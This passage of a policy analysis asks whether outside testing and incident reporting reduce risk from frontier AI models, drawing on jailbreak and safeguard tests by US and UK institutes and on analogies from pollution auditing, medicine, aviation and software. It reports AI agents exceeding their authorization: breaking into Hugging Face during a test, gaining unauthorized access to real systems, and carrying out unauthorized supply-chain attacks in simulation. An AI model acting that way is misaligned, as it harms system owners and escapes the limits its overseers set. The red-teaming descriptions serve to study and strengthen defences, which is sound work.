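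GovAI identifies three resulting problems. Developers use different methods, baselines and formats, so officials struggle to compare their results. Evaluations focus on the public version of a model and less consistently cover trusted access programmes, which may give selected customers a less restricted version. Officials also know little about what a company does when it finds a new biological risk, before or after release.

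To make results comparable, GovAI wants developers to report uplift in a standard format, along with tests of how well their safeguards withstand attempts at biological misuse. It also wants them to evaluate trusted access separately. The fault SecureBio found in GPT-6.2 Astra shows why, since it was a concern partly because OpenAI might turn the filters off for trusted customers.

The remaining priorities cover the response to a worrying discovery. Developers would set up processes to monitor biological risk after release, escalate findings within the company and report incidents. They would also specify a response for each capability threshold. In the invented jailbreak case, a company could decide beforehand who investigates, who may suspend the customer's access and what evidence would lead it to inform the AI Office. Staff would then not have to settle these questions while a launch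 or a valuable contract was at stake.

Unlike the incident deadlines, these recommendations would bring some hazards to officials' attention before anyone was hurt. But the Code is voluntary, and some proposals depend on the AI Office issuing or revising guidance. The changes could still affect companies that have not signed, because the European Commission uses the Code when judging whether their alternative methods are good enough.

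The recommendations apply to general-purpose models with systemic risk, so they would not help the group that found the fault in the university's protein model. Changing the law's scope would not be enough to extend them to such models, because a university that has published a model's weights has no customer accounts to monitor or suspend and would depend on other scientists to tell it what the model can do.

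## Is there evidence that testing and reporting reduce risk?

Outside testers have repeatedly found faults in AI models, and developers have fixed many of them. Nobody has yet shown that these fixes prevented an attack or an accident. An accurate test result, a fix, a repaired hazard and a fall in harm are separate outcomes, and there is much more evidence for some than for others.

| Evidence | How much exists for AI | What it leaves open |
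|---|---|---|
| An outside finding changed a safeguard or a release | Many fixes at two companies, mostly described by the companies themselves, and very few delays | Whether anyone would have exploited the fault |
| Later tests or events confirmed a test result | A few cases, mainly in cyber security | Whether biology tests predict as well |
| Someone reported a hazard and others repaired it | A handful, most clearly Microsoft's DNA screening case | How many hazards went unreported |
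| Harm in the world fell | None | Whether testing and reporting work |

### Fixes that followed outside tests

Two company accounts from 12 September 2025 describe most of the known fixes. Both concern work with the US testing centre CAISI and the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI).

OpenAI reports in *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) that CAISI found two security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer for its user. In some circumstances, a skilled attacker could have taken over the agent's session and impersonated the user on other websites. CAISI's demonstration of the attack worked about half the time. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day.

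From May 2025, AISI repeatedly looked for ways past the biological safeguards of ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5, and OpenAI strengthened them between attempts. AISI sent more than a dozen detailed reports, which led OpenAI to change its software, how it enforced its rules and how it trained its filters. According to OpenAI, AISI thought the safeguards had become substantially stronger. AISI could still defeat the whole system, but this took sophisticated techniques and triggered so many warnings that OpenAI would probably have banned a real attacker before the attack succeeded.

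Unlike a real attacker, AISI could read internal documents and the reasoning of OpenAI's monitoring models, and it faced no account bans because OpenAI had turned them off. Malicious users might never have found some of these flaws, so counting the fixes probably overestimates how much they reduced the risk.

Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes similar work on the filters that protect Claude. The two institutes tested several versions before the release of Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, and found weaknesses before and after release. Anthropic patched some of them, but it restructured its safeguards in response to one universal jailbreak because a patch would have stopped only that method. The restructuring is stronger evidence that testing reduces risk than a patch would be, since a company is unlikely to rebuild a system over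 a trivial finding.

NIST, which runs CAISI, says CAISI's work led to concrete security improvements at both companies, and AISI welcomed the two accounts. But both agencies refer readers to the companies for details, so the companies are the only public source on which flaws they fixed and how well the fixes worked. Neither company published a before-and-after measurement, such as how many hours a skilled tester needed to get past the safeguards in May and in August.

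The change to GPT-6.2 Astra in November 2026 is better documented, because SecureBio itself reported the fault, retested the updated model and published both results. However, this evidence covers only one fault in one model.

OpenAI says that GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests in its tests of cyber jailbreaks, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol, so the share that got through fell by about four-fifths. The company credits new training techniques, and its safety overview mentions a programme of internal and external jailbreak testing. Outsiders can't tell how much of the improvement came from outside testers. OpenAI also tests new models against jailbreaks from earlier rounds, which shows that those jailbreaks no longer work but provides little evidence about new ones.

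Outside experts can also help build safeguards. Anthropic developed a filter for nuclear misuse with the US National Nuclear Security Administration and now uses it on conversations with Claude. Anthropic says early data suggest that the filter works well. But real attempts at nuclear misuse are presumably very rare, so false alarms are much easier to find in ordinary conversations than missed attempts.

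### Delays and higher risk ratings

Delays are harder to trace to a test. For example, Roytburg and Nolan (2026) reported in Fortune that the US government had asked OpenAI to restrict GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) says the company had spent several weeks looking for weaknesses and strengthening the system. It is unclear whether any particular test result prompted the request.

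Claude Fable 5 was suspended for 18 days when the government acted after learning of a jailbreak. This is the most drastic known response to a reported weakness. It shows that a report can lead to a model's suspension, but it doesn't show that the suspension reduced risk.

A developer can also respond to a test by raising a model's risk rating, which may bring stricter safeguards. Before releasing GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI said its own preliminary tests could not rule out the "Critical" level for hacking. A model reaches that level if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected real systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on such targets from a general instruction.

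*GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (AISI, 1 December 2026) reports that both models broke into a simulated company network in every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. AISI had designed the network with strong security and had not planted a way in. AISI says the result supports OpenAI's Critical rating, but OpenAI had already given that rating, so the test did not change the decision. There seems to be no public case of an outside test raising a developer's rating.

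### When testers disagree

Another outside tester, Irregular, had reached a less alarming result. Its *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* found that the model could consistently find and exploit serious weaknesses and averaged 100% in simulated network attacks, but Irregular saw no successful attacks on fully hardened targets.

The two results do not necessarily conflict, because the testers may have set different tasks or meant different things by "hardened". AISI's network had no active defenders, and a set-up error gave the models more initial access than AISI had intended. But anyone who took Irregular's result as the limit of what the model could do would have underestimated it. When only one evaluator tests a model, the evaluator's choice of targets can determine whether the model looks dangerous.

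AISI's result also had an effect outside OpenAI. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) reports that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre urged organizations to revisit their risk assessments. Testing can have this benefit even if the developer changes nothing, although a warning reduces risk only if organizations act on it.

Events have confirmed some results from hacking tests more directly. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test, which showed that such abilities work against real systems. Biology has no equivalent event, and the closest substitute is a laboratory trial. The largest such trial found no significant uplift on its main measure, so it did not confirm the more worrying interpretation of models' high scores on written tests.

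### Findings with no visible effect

On 28 September 2026, AISI reported that GPT-6 Astra carried out unauthorized supply-chain attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models. A supply-chain attack reaches its target through software that the target relies on. OpenAI had already released the model, and it is unclear whether the company changed anything in response.

An evaluation can also give a developer nothing to act on. *GPT-5.6 Lands in Limbo* reports that METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol's ability to act autonomously was inconclusive. A developer under pressure to launch may treat an inconclusive result much like a pass, even though it isn't reassuring.

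Evo 2 is the clearest case of a finding that came too late, because studies exposed the weakness of its data exclusion months after its weights were released.

These cases are probably a small and unrepresentative sample. Companies have a reason to describe flaws they fixed and little reason to describe warnings they rejected. Brundage and colleagues say that developers can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of assessments that use non-public information. Nobody publishes the total number of serious findings, so the public can't tell how often developers act on them. Fifteen publicly known fixes would mean that developers are very responsive if testers made 16 serious findings in total, but that they ignored most findings if testers made 100.

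### An experiment with pollution auditors

The best evidence that making testing more independent can reduce harm comes from factories in Gujarat, India. Certain polluting plants there must hire a private auditor each year to measure their emissions and report to the regulator. As with most AI evaluations, the company being inspected chooses the auditor and usually pays. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) tested the effect of changing this arrangement.

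Over two years, they compared 233 randomly chosen plants under a new system with 240 that kept the old one. The new system had four parts:

- **Assignment.** The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant could not choose another.
- **Payment.** A central fund paid auditors a flat fee of 45,000 rupees. Plants under the old system reported paying about 24,000, which was often less than an honest audit cost.
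- **Back-checks.** Engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the auditors' measurements, usually within a couple of weeks and without warning.
- **Rewards for accuracy.** In the second year, auditors whose readings were closest to the back-checks earned 52,500 rupees per audit, and the least accurate earned 35,000.

Under the old system, auditors routinely reported pollution just below the legal limit. They reported that about 85% of readings met the standard, but back-checks found that only about 56% did. Under the new system, auditors reported about 67% and back-checks found about 62%, so the gap between reported and actual compliance shrank by about 80%.

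The auditing firms that worked under both systems at the same time reported more honestly under the new one, so the improvement is unlikely to have come from attracting better auditors. But auditors under the new system still misreported some readings. They put 39% of readings in the range just below the limit, where back-checks found only 14%.

When the researchers measured pollution about six months after the last audits, it was 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants under the new system than at comparison plants (95% confidence interval roughly 0.02 to 0.41). A few extremely dirty plants in the comparison group account for part of this difference. When the researchers capped the most extreme readings, the estimate fell to between 0.11 and 0.14, depending on the cap, and remained only just significant. They had reason to think the extreme readings were genuine.

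The share of readings that met the legal standard rose by only 2.7 percentage points, which was not statistically significant. Most of the reduction came from the dirtiest plants, which cleaned up because an honest report was likely to bring a severe penalty. The regulator threatened or ordered closure or disconnection in more than 70% of cases where pollution exceeded ten times the limit, but in fewer than 10% where it was less than 1.5 times the limit.

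### What carries over to AI

The conflict of interest is the clearest parallel with AI evaluation. An independent fund could address it by paying evaluators and assigning them to models. Back-checks could also work, with a second team repeating a random fifth of the tests on the same version of the model without the first team knowing which ones.

However, the experiment tested the four changes together, so it can't show how much each contributed. Reported pollution jumped when rewards for accuracy began, which suggests that the rewards helped. Duflo and colleagues expected some of the other changes to do little alone. For example, a higher fee without back-checks might just increase a dishonest auditor's profit. A common fund for AI evaluations could therefore do little if nobody checked the evaluators' work.

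The gains might also be smaller in AI because its evaluations have different problems. Many auditors in Gujarat apparently reported some measurements they hadn't taken, but there is no comparable evidence of invented results in AI evaluation. The known problems there are short deadlines, limited access and uncertain methods, which paying evaluators differently would not solve.

Back-checks are also easier to interpret for pollution, because two laboratories that measure the same chemical in the same pipe should get similar readings. Skilled evaluators might honestly disagree about whether a model could help a novice, as AISI's and Irregular's different results suggest. Accuracy bonuses would suit a repeatable measure, such as a refusal rate, but could discourage evaluators from trying unusual tests that nobody else would repeat.

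Random assignment requires enough auditors to choose from and a legal duty to accept the one assigned. Gujarat had 42 auditing firms in the first year, but very few organizations can test a model's biological abilities. Most American AI developers could refuse an evaluator they disliked, and a university that publishes a small biological model may have no evaluator at all.

Honest reports led to cleaner plants only because owners could foresee penalties. The European Commission's new enforcement powers create a similar prospect of penalties, but they are too recent to judge. If penalties are unlikely, more accurate evaluations might improve public knowledge without changing developers' behaviour.

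### Reporting in medicine, aviation and software

Other industries have long used reporting systems, but much more is known about how many reports they receive than about how much harm the reports prevent.

**Medicine.** Most suspected side effects of drugs go unreported. Hazell and Shakir's *Under-reporting of adverse drug reactions* (2006) reviewed 37 studies and found a median under-reporting rate of 94%. A doctor may not connect a symptom with a drug, or may assume someone else has reported it.

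Even incomplete reports can reveal a danger. In 1998, American doctors began using RotaShield, a vaccine against rotavirus, which causes a severe stomach infection in infants. By July 1999, the national reporting system had received 15 reports of a bowel obstruction in vaccinated babies. Officials suspended their recommendation of the vaccine, further studies confirmed the link, and the manufacturer withdrew it. The withdrawal ended the harm from RotaShield but left American infants without any rotavirus vaccine until 2006, so a fall in reports about a withdrawn product doesn't show that total harm has fallen.

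Reporting can be much more complete when an event is easy to notice. Wei and Heim cite an estimate that 91% of collisions between wildlife and commercial aircraft reach the US regulator's reporting systems. Most reports came through one system, but at least ten others contributed. Air traffic staff supplied 7% of the reports and added information to another 7%. This is strong evidence that most collisions are reported, but it does not show that reporting reduces collisions.

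NASA's confidential reporting system exists partly because of a crash that a shared warning might have prevented. In December 1974, a TWA airliner hit a mountain near Washington, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had misunderstood the same kind of approach instruction and narrowly missed the same mountain. United warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach TWA.

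Flying has become much safer since NASA's confidential reporting system began in 1976, but airlines also adopted better engines, training and collision warnings over the same period. The system covered the whole country from the start, so researchers have no comparison group to show how much of the improvement came from the reports. Counting reports doesn't help either, because a rise could mean more danger or more willingness to report.

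The evidence on repairs is better for software. Arora, Krishnan and colleagues found in *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patch Release Behavior* (2010) that publishing a security flaw made a company nearly two and a half times as likely to release a fix at any given moment.

Even a quick fix can lead to more attacks at first. Arora, Nandkumar and Telang's *Does information security attack frequency increase with vulnerability disclosure?* (2006) found that releasing a fix for a previously unknown flaw caused a spike in attacks, which then gradually declined. Attackers can use the fix to find the flaw and exploit it on computers whose owners have not yet installed the update. Some users of an open-weight AI model may never install the update, so attackers may be able to exploit the flaw in their copies indefinitely.

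AI hazards are probably more like drug side effects than bird strikes, because they can be harder to notice. A bird strike leaves a dent, but someone who gets dangerous biological help from a model may leave no sign visible to others. The Microsoft case shows that a confidential report can lead to widespread repairs, and developers have also acted on their own reports. For example, Anthropic disclosed on 30 July 2026 that Claude models had gained unauthorized access to real computer systems in three incidents, and later described changes it had made. None of these cases shows what share of AI hazards gets reported.

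### Why attack statistics will stay thin

A fall in attacks would be the most convincing evidence, but attacks with AI-designed or AI-assisted biological weapons are too rare to count. Suppose they occur independently at a constant average rate of *r* a year. The chance of seeing none in *t* years is:

*e*<sup>−*rt*</sup>

If the true rate is one attack a year, the chance of three years without one is *e*<sup>−3</sup>, or about 5%. Three years without an attack therefore rule out rates above about one a year at 95% confidence, but any lower rate remains possible.

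| True rate | Chance of no attack in three years |
|---|---|
| One a year | 5% |
| One every two years | 22% |
| One every five years | 55% |
| One every ten years | 74% |

If testing cut the rate from one attack every five years to one every ten, a three-year period would most likely pass without an attack both before and after the change. Researchers would need about 46 attacks in the period before the change and 23 in an equal period after it to have an 80% chance of detecting a halving at the usual 5% significance level. If the initial rate were one attack every ten years, each period would have to last about 460 years.

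The calculation is also too generous because it assumes nothing else changes. Models are improving quickly, DNA suppliers are changing their screening, and users around the world have access to many of the same models. A decade with few or no attacks could mean that testing worked, that the models were never very useful to attackers, or that few people wanted to attack.

Near misses are more common than accidents and would give researchers more data, but the number of reports tracks risk only if the share of near misses that people report stays the same. Suppose near misses fall from 400 a year to 200 when a new reporting system is introduced, and the share reported rises from 10% to 30%. Reports would rise from 40 to 60 a year even though near misses had halved.

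### False reassurance

Critics worry that testing could increase risk if people become less careful after a model passes. As a hypothetical example, suppose 5 models in 100 are dangerous and every model has safeguards that stop 90% of misuse. The remaining risk equals that of half an unprotected dangerous model (5 × 0.1 = 0.5).

Suppose a test identifies four of the five dangerous models, and developers remove the safeguards from every model that passes. The missed model now has a danger of 1, and the other four, which keep their safeguards, have a danger of 0.1 each. The total rises from 0.5 to 1.4, nearly three times as high, even though the test is accurate.

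If developers instead keep the safeguards on every model, and improve those on the four identified models until they stop 99% of misuse, the same test reduces the danger by more than two-thirds, to 0.14 (0.1 + 4 × 0.01). The objection therefore applies much more strongly to removing protection from models that pass than to adding it to models that fail. An evaluator can help by stating which dangers the test could have missed.

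### Open-weight substitutes

A safeguard on a closed model does little if an attacker can download an equally useful model without one. SecureBio's BioTIER study estimated that closed models are about four months ahead of open-weight ones. In hacking, AISI found that the gap was narrower than the 6 to 10 months it measured in 2025. That comparison covers progress up to February 2026, and AISI warns that it does not predict whether open-weight models will match the larger advances that followed.

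Supporters of testing reply that even a short delay gives defenders time to prepare, as it did for the organizations with early access to Claude Mythos. But a four-month delay may be too short for biology. Microsoft's team needed ten months of confidential work to repair DNA screening software, so an open-weight model with the same ability could have appeared before the repair was half finished.

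The objection also supports testing open-weight models before release, because testing only closed models would push the most determined users towards models nobody had tested.

### Costs to research and risks from testing

Testing and safeguards also burden people who mean no harm. Scientists may face refusals, wait for approval or lose a tool they depend on, as all of Anthropic's Fable customers did in June 2026. Testing can cause the kind of harm it is meant to prevent, as in the attack on Hugging Face. AISI has also published an incident report about unauthorized behaviour by an agent in one of its routine cyber evaluations. It has since tightened the security of its tests and says more work remains.

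One response is to give vetted users more freedom. *GPT-5.6 Lands in Limbo* reports that OpenAI plans to offer vetted organizations versions with fewer safeguards for high-risk work in cybersecurity, biology and chemistry. This would reduce the burden on approved researchers, but it would not help unapproved students, and it would make stolen accounts more valuable to attackers.

Deciding whether the costs are worthwhile requires an estimate of the harm avoided. Duflo and colleagues tentatively estimated that the reform in Gujarat had costs of about $1,300 per plant and benefits of about $7,300. They could do this because they had measured pollution at plants with and without the reform.

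For AI, a government can at least calculate how effective testing would need to be to justify its cost. Suppose testing and safeguards cost society $200 million a year, including lost research, and a successful attack would cause $100 billion of damage. The measures would pay for themselves if they reduced the annual chance of an attack by 0.2 percentage points, for example from 1% to 0.8%. A change that small would not be detectable in attack records, so the government would have to rely on expert judgement about how likely an attack is and how much the safeguards hinder it.
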